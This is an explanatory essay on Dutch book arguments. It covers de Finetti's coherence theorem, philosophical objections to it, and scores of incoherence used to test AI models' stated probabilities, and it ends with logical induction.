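# Dutch Books as a Test of an AI System's Beliefs

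## What a Dutch book shows about a set of probabilities

A Dutch book is a set of bets on which one side loses money however things turn out. Since the 1920s, philosophers and statisticians have used the idea to argue that degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability. Researchers now also use it to examine the probabilities that language models and other AI systems give, because they can find a Dutch book long before anybody knows which of those probabilities were accurate.

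People usually grade a forecaster by comparing its probabilities with what happens. If a system gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.8, we can check the next day, and a few hundred such forecasts make a track record. But people also ask models about events decades away and claims that nobody knows how to check, where the outcomes come too late to help or are never known. The economist Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes looking instead at how a model's answers fit together. Whoever writes the questions knows which events exclude each other and which contain others, so they can compare the answers with one another without labels, outcomes or human ratings.

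A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Credences can be turned into bets using a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A system's price for the ticket is its stated probability for the statement, treated as the amount at which it will either buy or sell the ticket. The bettor is the adversary who chooses the tickets and decides whether the system buys or sells each one. Settlement is when the truth becomes known and the ticket pays.

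Now suppose a system gives probability 0.6 to the statement that people will be living on Mars in 2070. In a separate query, it gives 0.6 to the statement that nobody will be. The bettor sells the system both tickets for a total of 1.20, and exactly one will pay out.

| What happens | Ticket on "people live on Mars" | Ticket on "nobody does" | System's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People live on Mars in 2070 | 1 − 0.60 = +0.40 | 0 − 0.60 = −0.60 | −0.20 |
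| Nobody lives on Mars in 2070 | 0 − 0.60 = −0.60 | 1 − 0.60 = +0.40 | −0.20 |

The system loses 0.20 in either row. If both prices had been 0.3, the bettor would have bought the two tickets for 0.60 and collected 1.

The bettor needs no opinion about Mars to do this, because the sure loss of 0.20 comes from the two prices alone. A bettor who knew the outcome would make more money by selling the system only the worthless ticket, but that would be a different kind of loss. As Hájek notes in *Dutch Book Arguments*, a survey of the philosophical literature, even complete knowledge of the outcomes only lets someone win in the circumstances that happen to hold, and does not let them inflict a loss *come what may*.

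### De Finetti's theorem and its converse

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, mentioned the point almost in passing in "Truth and Probability" (1926), where he wrote that someone who broke the laws of probability "could have a book made against him by a cunning bettor". The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti came to the idea independently and built a theory of probability on it. In that theory, as Skyrms explains in *Coherence*, your probability for a statement simply is the value you place on a contract that pays a pound of gold if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. (Where the name "Dutch book" comes from is unclear. Hájek finds it in print by 1955.)

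The laws in question are three, and for each of them Hájek gives a short recipe for taking money from anyone who breaks it.

- No probability is negative. A system with a price of −0.1 would pay somebody 0.1 to take away a ticket that can never cost its holder anything.
- A certainty has probability 1. A system that prices a certainty at 0.9 will sell the ticket for 0.9 and then has to pay out 1.
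- If two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Say the prices are 0.2 and 0.3 for the two statements and 0.6 for "one or the other". The system sells the two separate tickets for 0.5 and buys the combined one for 0.6. It is down 0.1, and from then on every payout it receives matches one that it owes.

The Mars prices cannot satisfy all the laws of probability at once. The two statements can't both be true, so a bet on "one or the other" should cost the sum of their prices, 1.20. But one of them must be true, so the same bet should cost 1.

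The theorem also applies when a list of questions leaves out some cases, as real lists do. Suppose a system gives 0.2 to "people live on Mars in 2070" and 0.3 to "people live on Mars in 2070 and have a parliament there". No single law relates just these two numbers, but the missing case, people on Mars with no parliament, would need a probability of −0.1 for the probabilities to add up. The bettor sells the system the parliament ticket for 0.3 and buys the other ticket from it for 0.2. The system starts 0.1 down and never gets it back, because whenever the parliament ticket pays, the system owes the same amount on the other one.

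According to de Finetti's theorem, as Andrews states it, for any finite list of statements, no Dutch book exists against a set of prices if and only if at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes yields exactly those prices. Prices that meet this condition are coherent.

The mathematics is short. Write $p_i$ for the price of statement $i$, and let $v_{ij}$ be 1 if statement $i$ is true in outcome $j$ and 0 if it is false. Let $b_i$ be the number of tickets on statement $i$ that the bettor buys, with a minus sign for tickets that the bettor sells. The bettor's profit in outcome $j$ is then

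$$\Pi_j = \sum_i b_i\,(v_{ij} - p_i).$$

If the prices are coherent, some distribution, with probability $q_j$ for outcome $j$, gives $p_i = \sum_j q_j v_{ij}$ for every statement. Under that distribution, each ticket's price equals its average payoff, so the bettor's average profit is 0 whatever tickets the bettor picked. Profits that average to 0 cannot all be positive, so the bettor fails to profit in at least one outcome. This is the converse theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved separately in 1955.

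A graph can show why incoherent prices allow a Dutch book. One axis is the price of "people live on Mars" and the other is the price of "nobody does". The two possible outcomes are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and coherent prices are the points on the straight line between them. The system's prices, (0.6, 0.6), lie off that line. A flat boundary can always be drawn between the region that the outcomes span and a point outside it, and the direction at right angles to that boundary gives the stakes of a winning book. Here that direction is one ticket of each kind, which the bettor sells because the prices are too high. With more statements, the graph has more dimensions but the argument is the same.

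People often leave out the converse, which says that coherent prices are not open to Dutch books. Without it, the theorem would give nobody a reason to be coherent. Hájek observes that everyone who breaks the laws of probability will eventually die, but this is no reason to follow them, because those who follow them die too. Similarly, if coherent prices were also open to Dutch books, finding one would not show that a set of prices was incoherent. Andrews stresses that the equivalence is also useful for testing AI systems, because once a set of answers has passed the full check, no other test of the same answers can find a breach of the probability laws. However, the theorem gives only a yes or a no, so giving a claim and its negation 0.51 each fails just as giving them 0.9 each does. Measuring the size of a failure takes additional methods.

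### Coherent, calibrated, accurate

Coherence is different from calibration and accuracy, though the three are easy to confuse. A system is calibrated if the statements to which it gives probability $p$ turn out true a fraction $p$ of the time. It is accurate if its credences are close to what turns out to be true. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

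Any one of the three can occur without the others. Suppose someone repeatedly tosses two fair coins and, in every round, asks three systems for the probability of "two heads", "exactly one head" and "at least one head". In the long run, these happen in a quarter, a half and three quarters of the rounds.

| System | Its prices, in the order above | Bettor's sure profit per round | Calibrated? | Brier score |
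|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that coins always land heads | 1, 0, 1 | none | no | 0.50 |
| Answers one half to everything | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | yes | 0.25 |
| Sees the coins before answering | 0.9 for whatever is true, 0.2 for whatever is false | 0.20 | no | 0.025 |

The system that is certain of heads is coherent, because its answers follow a probability distribution. But that distribution is a very bad one, since the statements the system calls certain come true only half the time.

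The system that answers one half to everything is calibrated, because half of the statements put to it are true. A bettor can still take 0.50 from it each round by selling it "two heads" and "exactly one head" for 1.00 together and buying "at least one head" from it for 0.50, because the payouts cancel in every outcome.

The system that sees the coins is by far the best informed, with a Brier score one-tenth that of the one-half system, but its prices still never add up to 1. It is also miscalibrated, because the statements it prices at 0.9 are always true and those it prices at 0.2 are always false. Accuracy guarantees coherence only at a Brier score of exactly 0, where every true statement is priced at 1 and every false one at 0.

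For questions about 2070, the last two columns of that table stay blank until 2070. A tester can fill in the bettor's profit today, but by that measure the system with the worst Brier score is the best of the three. Andrews notes that a model can satisfy every axiom of rational choice with a terrible prior and a terrible utility function. The coin example cannot show whether coherence and accuracy tend to go together in actual models, which is an empirical question.

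### Is a sure loss a fault of belief?

The philosophical argument built on this theorem concludes that incoherent credences are irrational. Hájek lays out the steps: an agent's credences match its betting prices; prices that break the laws of probability allow a Dutch book; an agent with such prices can be made to lose whatever happens; and an agent that can be made to lose in this way is irrational. Critics have attacked every step except the second, which is the mathematical theorem and is undisputed.

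The simplest objection is that nobody has to bet. An incoherent agent can decline the bets that would make up a Dutch book, and in most places nobody is offering them. Hájek compares the possibility of a Dutch book to the possibility of a painful death in Venice, which only people who go to Venice face and which is hardly a reason to stay at home. Defenders have answered by imagining forced betting, in which the agent must post prices and an opponent then decides which bets the agent buys or sells. Testing an AI system's probabilities works more or less this way, since the trades happen on paper at the system's stated numbers and the system can't refuse them. The objection therefore does little against the test, but it does count against inferring from a failed test that the system would lose money in the world.

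Forced betting can penalize a credence that seems reasonable, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a statement that the agent knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, with no idea which. Any price strictly between 0 and 1 leads to a sure loss, because the statement has the same truth value in every possible outcome. A blind guess of 0 or 1 might avoid the loss, so a rule that condemns every sure loss would favor guessing, even though 0.5 seems more reasonable for an agent with no idea. One reply, from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, is to count only losses that occur in every outcome that is possible *as far as the agent can tell*. This makes 0.5 acceptable, but the verdict then depends on what the agent can work out, which matters for an AI system asked about unproved mathematics.

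The need for money also affects which bets people accept. Someone who needs one more dollar for the bus home may gamble for it at terrible odds without holding any strange beliefs about the gamble. De Finetti wanted to keep the stakes small to avoid such problems, but Ramsey had already noticed that people may not bother with small sums. Delay distorts prices as well. A ticket that pays 1 in the year 2070 if the statement is true is worth less than 0.5 today to someone who thinks the statement has an even chance of being true. A patient bettor could buy tickets on both sides from that person for well under 1 in total, but this would not reveal any confusion about Mars.

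The standard repair is to let the tickets pay in utility, meaning units of whatever the agent values. Hájek objects that utility is usually defined through a theorem by which an agent with orderly preferences already counts as having coherent credences, so the Dutch book would have nothing left to prove. A tester who reads stated probabilities directly as prices avoids the problems of the bus fare and the delay, because the "money" is only a way of adding up the numbers. This works by stipulation, and it doesn't show how the system would handle real money.

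A subtler objection concerns bets in combination. The Mars book requires the system to buy two tickets, but being willing to pay 0.60 for either one does not mean it should pay 1.20 for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who has four dollars and needs two for the bus. This person might happily risk two dollars on either of two wagers and sensibly refuse to take both. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) separates the two assumptions involved, one fixing the fair price of a single bet and the other the price of a whole book of bets. The package principle is philosophers' name for the assumption that the price of the book is the sum of the single prices.

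Stating the stakes in utility solves the bus-fare problem, but bets can still interfere with each other in other ways. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood, while knowing that she hates his betting on politics. Placing the Labour bet then makes her good mood less likely. He does not think the argument can simply set such cases aside, since an agent's only incoherence might lie in those propositions. The principle is even less plausible for infinitely many bets. In an example from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices. Eve gains from each further slice, but God expels her from the Garden if she eats infinitely many. Most of these problems don't arise for a finite set of bets on paper, because a notional ticket on Mars, for example, doesn't affect Mars or anyone's relationships.

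Hájek's best-known objection is that if openness to a sure loss counts against incoherence, openness to a sure gain should count in its favor. Suppose the bettor buys both Mars tickets at 0.60 instead of selling them. The system takes in 1.20, pays out 1, and is 0.20 better off for certain. Every incoherent set of prices allows a sure gain as well as a sure loss, and Hájek calls the parallel argument, that one therefore ought to be incoherent, the Czech book argument.

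His answer is that an agent should accept bets at any better price as well as at its exact price. Under that rule, coherent agents can have sure gains too. For example, an agent that prices both Mars tickets at 0.5 will buy the pair from someone selling them at 0.4 each. But only incoherent agents are open to sure losses, which is the asymmetry the Dutch book argument needs. An incoherent agent would still do well if everyone around it offered generous prices, which is a reason not to rest the argument on consequences at all.

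Many defenders of the Dutch book argument treat the bettor as only a dramatic device. Skyrms and Brad Armendt champion this reading and find it in Ramsey. On their view, the fault is there before anyone offers a ticket. Ramsey objected that an incoherent person's choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". In the Mars case, the two tickets together pay 1 no matter what, so they are equivalent to 1 in cash. The system values the same thing at 1 under one description and at 1.20 under another, which Armendt calls divided-mind inconsistency. If that is the fault, refusing to bet does not cure it, and it makes no difference whether the bettor or the system gains the 0.20.

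This seems the best version of the argument, and it fits cases like the Mars prices well but others badly. Someone who gives Fermat's Last Theorem 0.9 because they haven't heard about the proof is incoherent by a strict standard, but they have missed a mathematical truth rather than put two values on one thing. Hájek similarly wonders whether failing to recognize two logically equivalent sentences as equivalent is inconsistency or just a lack of logical omniscience. Anyone who rejects the package principle will also deny having put two values on one thing. The philosopher David Christensen has asked whether a flaw in how an agent values bets is a flaw in its beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument establishes that incoherence is a defect of evaluation, given idealizing assumptions about how credences and bets connect, but this does not make every incoherent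 agent irrational all things considered.

Those idealizing assumptions matter more than they appear to. Brian Hedden has pointed out that the step from credences to fair prices already assumes that the credences in a statement and its negation sum to 1, which is part of what the argument was meant to prove. Suppose the system in the Mars example has credence 0.6 on each side and values a ticket by weighting the gain and the loss with those credences. At a price of 0.60, it weights a gain of 0.40 by 0.6 and a loss of 0.60 by 0.6, which gives a total of −0.12, so it judges the bet to be a bad one. For both tickets, the gain and loss balance at a price of 0.50. The system would therefore post 0.50 for each, and no bettor could make a book from the pair, even though its credences would still be incoherent. Testers avoid this problem if they treat a model's stated probabilities as its prices.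 Their test then detects a contradiction among the numbers the model states, whether or not those numbers are its beliefs.

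## Turning a Dutch book into a score

A forecaster fails de Finetti's test if its probabilities contradict each other even slightly, and one that answers hundreds of related questions one at a time will almost certainly do so somewhere. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) lists a series of psychological studies in which people's credences also broke the laws of probability, sometimes slightly and sometimes badly. If everyone fails, it is more useful to measure how badly each forecaster does.

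The bettor can make the sure loss as large as they like by betting more at the same prices. In the Mars example, the system loses 0.20 on one ticket of each kind and 200 on a thousand of each. A score therefore has to divide the loss by some measure of how big the bets were. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, of Carnegie Mellon University, worked out several ways to do this in a series of papers that led to "Measures of Incoherence" (2003).

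### What to divide by

When the system buys a Mars ticket for 0.60, it puts in 0.60, the bettor puts in 0.40, and whoever is right takes the whole 1. This total is the stake of the bet, and each side can lose at most what it put in. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models for Degrees of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) defines the "rate of loss" as the sure loss divided by what the incoherent side puts in, and the "rate of profit" as the sure loss divided by what its opponent puts in. A third option is to divide by the whole stake. Each of these three divisors can be either added up over all the bets or taken only from the bet where it is largest, which gives the six versions that De Bona and Staffel single out.

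The six scores below are for the Mars prices of 0.6 and 0.6, which give a sure loss of 0.20 on one ticket of each kind.

| Divide the sure loss by | Added up over both bets | Largest single bet |
|---|---|---|
| The whole stake | 0.20 / 2.00 = 0.10 | 0.20 / 1.00 = 0.20 |
| What the system puts in | 0.20 / 1.20 = 0.17 | 0.20 / 0.60 = 0.33 |
| What the bettor puts in | 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 | 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50 |

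The system can never lose 1.20, because one of its two tickets always pays. The divisor adds up the worst loss from each bet considered separately. For this pair, the bettor does best with equal numbers of the two tickets in all six versions. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* works through a mirror image of the top left entry, in which someone gives heads and tails a probability of 0.2 each. The bettor buys both tickets for 0.40 and collects 1, so the score is 0.60 / 2 = 0.30.

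The choice between the six versions matters because they don't always rank forecasters in the same order. Suppose exactly one of three parties will win an election. One system prices their tickets at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and another prices them at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Both sets of prices add up to 1.5, so both systems score 0.50 / 3 = 0.17 if we divide by the total stake, and 0.33 if we divide by what the systems themselves put in.

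Dividing the sure profit by what the bettor puts up gives the two systems different scores. Schervish and colleagues give the rate of profit for these prices as 1/3 for the first system and 3/7 for the second. The difference comes from the second system's ticket priced at 0.2, on which the bettor would have to put up 0.80 to win 0.20. The bettor does better to sell only the other two, putting up 0.40 and 0.30 for a sure profit of 0.30. This measure suits an investor who cares about the return on capital, but it is less natural for a tester, since the bettor in a test has no capital to tie up.

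Certainties are another reason to divide the loss by the whole stake rather than by one side's contribution. Suppose a system prices a certainty at 0.99 and the bettor buys the ticket. The system has put in 0.01 and loses all of it, so its rate of loss is 1. A system that prices the same certainty at 0.01 loses its entire contribution of 0.99, so its rate of loss is also 1, although its price is far worse. De Bona and Staffel recommend reserving the measures based on one side's contribution for claims that could be either true or false.

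### The largest book and the nearest coherent prices

Guaranteed profit is the version in the top left of the table, the most that a bettor can be sure of winning per unit of total stake. For two tickets, one can find the best book by eye. For longer lists, Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, have a computer search for it. With prices $p_i$, truth values $v_{ij}$ and bets $b_i$ as before, the guaranteed profit is

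$$G(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\;\min_j\;\sum_i b_i\,(v_{ij} - p_i).$$

The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome $j$. The minimum is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, and the maximum is the largest worst-case profit that any choice of bets can achieve. The result is never below 0, because the bettor can decline to bet.

This is a linear program, meaning a problem of maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints, for which fast standard methods exist. To put it in that form, let $t$ be the profit that the bettor can be sure of, and split each $b_i$ into tickets bought, $b_i^+$, and tickets sold, $b_i^-$, neither of which can be negative. The computer then maximizes $t$ subject to

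$$\sum_i (b_i^+ - b_i^-)(v_{ij} - p_i) \ge t \;\text{ for every outcome } j, \qquad \sum_i (b_i^+ + b_i^-) \le 1.$$

Andrews and Sarkar illustrate this with one model's answers about a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges add up to 0.7833, so a ticket on the wide range costs 0.0334 more than a ticket on each of the narrow ones combined. In the best book, the bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. The payouts cancel out no matter what the stock does, and the bettor keeps a third of 0.0334, or about 0.0111.

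Raising each of the two narrow prices by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by 0.0111 makes the three add up. The change to each price equals the bettor's profit. The same is true in the Mars example, where the guaranteed profit is 0.10 and moving each price by 0.10, to 0.5, is enough to make the pair coherent.

The two numbers are always equal. Guaranteed profit is the largest change that any single price has to undergo when one moves the prices to a coherent set, choosing that set to make this largest change as small as possible. In symbols, with $c$ standing for a coherent set of prices,

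$$G(p) = \min_{c \text{ coherent}}\;\max_i\;|p_i - c_i|.$$

One half of the proof needs only averages. Take any coherent prices $c$. Some probability distribution produces them, with probability $q_j$ for outcome $j$, so that $c_i = \sum_j q_j v_{ij}$. Whatever bets the bettor has chosen, the profit in the worst outcome is no more than the average profit under this distribution, and that average is

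$$\sum_j q_j \sum_i b_i (v_{ij} - p_i) = \sum_i b_i (c_i - p_i).$$

Each term on the right is at most $|b_i|$ times the largest gap between a stated price and its coherent counterpart. The $|b_i|$ add up to at most 1, so the sum is at most that largest gap. Therefore no book can guarantee a profit larger than the largest gap, and this holds for every coherent $c$, including the nearest one.

We still need to show that the bettor can get that much. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) gives a short proof of this result, which he presents as already known. The proof treats the problem as a game in which the bettor picks the bets $b$, an opponent picks the distribution $q$, and the opponent pays the bettor the average profit $\sum_i b_i (c_i - p_i)$.

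1. Suppose the bettor moves first. The opponent then puts all the probability on the outcome that is worst for the bettor, since no average is lower than its lowest entry. The best the bettor can do is $G(p)$.
2. Suppose the opponent moves first. The bettor now sees $c$ and puts the entire stake on the one statement with the largest gap, buying the ticket if its price is below $c_i$ and selling it if its price is above. This earns $\max_i |p_i - c_i|$, so the opponent picks the coherent $c$ that makes this as small as possible.
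3. The payment is linear in the bettor's choice and linear in the opponent's, and both choose from sets that are closed, bounded and free of dents. For games of this kind, the minimax theorem shows that the order of play makes no difference to the result. The amounts in steps 1 and 2 are therefore the same. ∎

The equality gives the score a meaning that doesn't depend on anybody betting. If the guaranteed profit is 0.10, making the prices coherent requires moving at least one of them by 0.10 or more, and it can be done without moving any of them by more than 0.10. The equality also limits the effect of rounding. If a coherent system reports its prices to four decimal places, no price moves by more than 0.00005, so rounding can create a guaranteed profit of at most 0.00005 per unit of stake. Andrews and Sarkar use this bound.

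### The largest correction or the total

Suppose we limit each bet to a stake of 1 instead of limiting the stakes taken together. The same proof works, except that in step 2 the bettor can put a full stake on every statement whose price is off instead of choosing one. The score is then $\sum_i |p_i - c_i|$, the smallest total correction that makes the prices coherent. De Bona and Staffel credit the result to a 2015 paper by De Bona and Marcelo Finger. For the Mars prices the total is 0.20, which matches the top right entry in the table.

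Adding up the corrections can reverse the ranking by guaranteed profit. Two systems might each assign probabilities to both sides of ten unrelated yes-or-no questions. System A gives 0.70 to both sides of one question and is coherent on the other nine. System B gives 0.65 to both sides of all ten. The guaranteed profit is 0.20 against A and 0.15 against B, so A looks worse. But the corrections add up to 0.40 for A and 3.00 for B, so B is much worse by that measure.

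De Bona and Staffel prefer the total because guaranteed profit depends only on the worst incoherence in the list, so anything milder elsewhere has no effect on it. In their most extreme example, an agent assigns credence 0 to a certainty. The bettor gets the ticket for free and collects 1. This is the highest possible guaranteed profit, so the agent's other credences make no difference.

For someone who wants to describe a forecaster's whole state of mind, the total does seem better. Testers have some reason to choose the other measure. Guaranteed profit always lies between 0 and 1, while the total grows with the number of questions, so that a version of system B with a hundred questions would score 30. Testers can also limit the damage from one bad answer by computing the profit separately for many small groups of questions and then averaging, as Andrews and Sarkar do for their stocks and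 dates. The worst answer then dominates only its own group. (A further version, the arbitrage metric, puts no cap on the stakes and has the bettor trade with a logarithmic market maker, whose prices move against the bettor as the bets grow.)

Konek objects to all of these scores because a smaller sure loss does not always make credences a better guide to action. In his example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, but gives heads and tails a credence of 0.2 each. He has to choose between two options. The first pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, while the second loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. By the true chances, they are worth 3.8 and 4.6 on average, so the second is better, and Joshua's credence of 0.2 in heads leads him to choose it.

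Suppose Joshua now repairs his credences by moving both toward 0.5. His guaranteed loss shrinks steadily from 0.30 to 0. But once his credence in heads rises above one third, acting on it means choosing the first option, which is worse. Acting on his credence in tails meant choosing the first option from the start, and he would switch to the second only if that credence exceeded two thirds, which it never does under this repair. If he instead kept heads at 0.2 and moved tails up to 0.8, his guaranteed loss would shrink at the same rate and his choices would only improve.

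Joshua can tell the two repairs apart because he knows something about the coin. The score is the same for both because it depends only on how far the two credences are from adding up to 1. It can still be a good measure of incoherence, but a model's guaranteed profit can fall because the model changed the one answer that was right.

### What happens when the list of statements grows

As Andrews and Sarkar point out, adding statements to the list can never lower the guaranteed profit, because the bettor can ignore the new tickets, and it will often raise it. For example, the Mars prices of 0.6 and 0.6 guarantee a profit of 0.10. If we add the statement that people live on Mars and have a parliament there, and the system prices the new ticket at 0.5, the guaranteed profit stays at 0.10. If the system prices it at 0.9, the bettor instead sells the system the new ticket and the "nobody lives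 on Mars" ticket for a total of 1.50. At most one of them can pay out, so the bettor keeps at least 0.50 on a stake of 2, and the guaranteed profit rises to 0.25.

Adding a statement to the list does not have to raise the score, even for a system that is already incoherent. De Bona and Staffel note that there is always a price for the new statement that leaves the amount of incoherence unchanged. Any price that fits with a nearest coherent set of prices for the old statements will do this. Still, comparisons between systems are fair only when both have priced the same list, because a low score on a short list may only mean that the tester didn't ask about the statements on which the system would have contradicted itself.

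This makes long lists with many logical connections attractive, but they are hard to check because the linear program has one constraint for every possible outcome. If the list contains $n$ statements that can be true or false independently, along with combinations of them, there are $2^n$ outcomes. That is about a million for 20 statements, which a computer can manage, but about $10^{30}$ for 100, which is too many to list.

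A cleverer method might avoid listing all the outcomes, but it would still face a hard problem. Deciding whether a set of prices on logical formulas is coherent, which computer scientists call probabilistic satisfiability, is NP-complete, a result for which Dragonevskiy cites Georgakopoulos and colleagues (1988) and Pitowsky (1991). So unless P = NP, no method can solve it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the list.

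Testing prices for coherence includes a standard problem in logic as a special case. If a system gives a price of 1 to every formula on a list, the prices are coherent exactly when at least one outcome makes all the formulas true. Deciding whether such an outcome exists is the satisfiability problem, the first problem shown to be NP-complete, so a fast general test for coherence would also solve satisfiability quickly. But a claim that $n$ prices are coherent is quick to verify given the right distribution, because a distribution with at most $n + 1$ outcomes of nonzero probability is always enough.

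NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and testers can choose easier cases. Andrews and Sarkar divide each day's stock return into four ranges, so there are 4 possible outcomes for one day and 256 for four days in a row. Their program covers every outcome, so it finds any contradiction among the answers they collected. The same design would be infeasible for a month of trading days unless the tester found a shortcut in the structure of the questions.

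### Bettors limited to a few statements

Weakening the bettor also keeps the work manageable. Dragonevskiy considers bettors who may combine tickets on at most $k$ statements, and only if a rule of logic connects those statements. With $k = 2$, the bettor can trade on a claim and its negation, or on two wordings of the same claim. With $k = 3$, the bettor can also use groups such as "A", "B" and "A and B", or "A", "if A then B" and "B".

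Dragonevskiy's Theorem 5 gives the largest profit that these bettors can guarantee. Within any one group, this is the largest single-price correction needed to make the group coherent, because the equality proved above applies to the group as if it were the whole list. A bettor limited to $k$ statements can guarantee the highest of these amounts over all the permitted groups. This profit never falls as $k$ rises, so each increase in $k$ gives a test at least as strict as the last. It reaches the full guaranteed profit when the bettor can trade on the entire list.

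Checking small groups of statements takes little computation. A list of 100 statements contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and each group of three has at most eight combinations of true and false. For any fixed group size $k$, the number of groups in a list of $n$ statements grows no faster than $n^k$, so the check runs in polynomial time.

A weak bettor can miss a large guaranteed profit, though. Suppose 100 candidates are standing for a post that only one of them can win, and a system gives each a probability of 0.5. Any two of these prices add up to 1, which is coherent for two candidates who cannot both win, so a bettor limited to pairs finds nothing. A bettor who can use the whole list sells the system all 100 tickets for 50 and pays out at most 1, for a guaranteed profit of 0.49 per unit of stake. If the system lowers each price to 0.1, a bettor limited to groups of ten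 finds nothing, but selling all 100 tickets still guarantees 0.09 per unit of stake.

Dragonevskiy uses the ladder to define understanding, saying that a model understands a vocabulary to degree $(k, \varepsilon)$ if no bettor limited to $k$ statements can guarantee a win of more than $\varepsilon$ against its answers. He argues that any bounded mind can only understand by degrees, because the full check is NP-hard. But "understanding" seems too strong a word for what the ladder tests, because the system from the coin example that was certain of heads would pass on every rung.

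The polynomial running time also depends on the tester already knowing which combinations of true and false are possible within each group. If the tester generated the questions from a template, it knows these combinations from the template. For arbitrary logical formulas, deciding whether even two of them can be true together is NP-complete.

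## Logical induction, a market that no efficient trader can exploit

The scores described so far all require the tester to know which combinations of true and false are possible. This can be hard to know for statements about mathematics or about what a long computer program will output. For example, the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 is logically true or logically false, so its only coherent price is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A system that hasn't worked out the digit and answers 0.1, because there are ten possible digits, is therefore open to a sure loss.

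*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) derives the same problem from the laws of probability. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is. No statement can be more probable than something it implies, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The argument applies to every theorem, however long its shortest proof. A coherent reasoner therefore cannot have logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows.

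People have known about the problem of logical non-omniscience since at least 1950, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote about it. The philosopher Ellery Eells explained what it means for Dutch books, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) takes up the point. A bettor can make a book of de Finetti's kind just by knowing one logical fact that the other side doesn't. The sure loss may then show only that the bettor has done more mathematics.

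More computing power would not solve this. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that no computer program can calculate coherent prices for all the sentences of arithmetic, if coherence includes a price of 1 for every theorem. If a program could, it could also go through the sentences in order and keep either each sentence or its negation, choosing one that leaves everything kept so far with a joint probability above 0. At least one of the two always does. The program would then produce a consistent set of answers to every question in arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

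Mercier and his colleagues do find coherent prices that a program can approach in the limit. The program's successive guesses converge on the right price, but nobody can tell at any point how close they are. Mercier and his colleagues consider such prices useless in practice. Logical induction starts from the same position and addresses what the guesses should be like along the way.

### Prices, proofs and traders

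*Logical Induction* came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Ten years later, the survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents it as one way to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

On each day $n$, the system posts a price $P_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1 for a ticket on each sentence $\varphi$ of a formal language. A deductive process also publishes a growing list of theorems. In the standard example, the list $D_n$ on day $n$ contains every sentence provable in at most $n$ characters from Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers.

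A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. The worlds still in play on day $n$ are those that respect "and", "or" and "not" and make every sentence in $D_n$ true. Worlds in which 1 + 1 is not 2 remain in play until the process publishes a proof that it is. The worlds in play replace the possible outcomes in de Finetti's theorem. They also make precise Pettigrew's suggestion to count only losses that occur in every outcome that is possible as far as the agent can tell.

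The bettor in this theory is a trader, a rule that fixes how many tickets to buy or sell on each sentence each day, as a function of all the prices up to and including that day's. A trader is efficient if a computer can write out its rule for day $n$ in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in $n$. Garrabrant and his co-authors thus limit the bettor's computing time, whereas Dragonevskiy weakened the bettor by limiting the number of statements in a book.

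The rule also has to be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in prices never makes an order jump. This is needed because the price setter has to anticipate orders that depend on the prices. For example, a sentence can amount to "my price today is below 0.5". If its price is below 0.5, the sentence is true and buyers make money; otherwise it is false and sellers make money. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5 would win at every price. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between.

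One simple trader compares the price of $\varphi$ with the price of the equivalent sentence "not not $\varphi$". If $\varphi$ is cheaper by 0.03, the trader buys 0.03 tickets on $\varphi$ and sells 0.03 tickets on the other sentence. The order shrinks to zero as the price difference does. This trader can make money without any information about what $\varphi$ means.

### What counts as exploitation

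Write $T_i(\varphi)$ for the number of tickets on $\varphi$ that the trader buys on day $i$, with a minus sign for sales, and $W(\varphi)$ for the value of a ticket in world $W$, which is 1 or 0. After day $n$, the trader's net worth in that world is

$$V_n(W) = \sum_{i \le n}\sum_{\varphi} T_i(\varphi)\,\bigl(W(\varphi) - P_i(\varphi)\bigr).$$

The trader exploits the market if these numbers, taken together over every day $n$ and every world in play on that day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it, and a system that posts such prices is a logical inductor.

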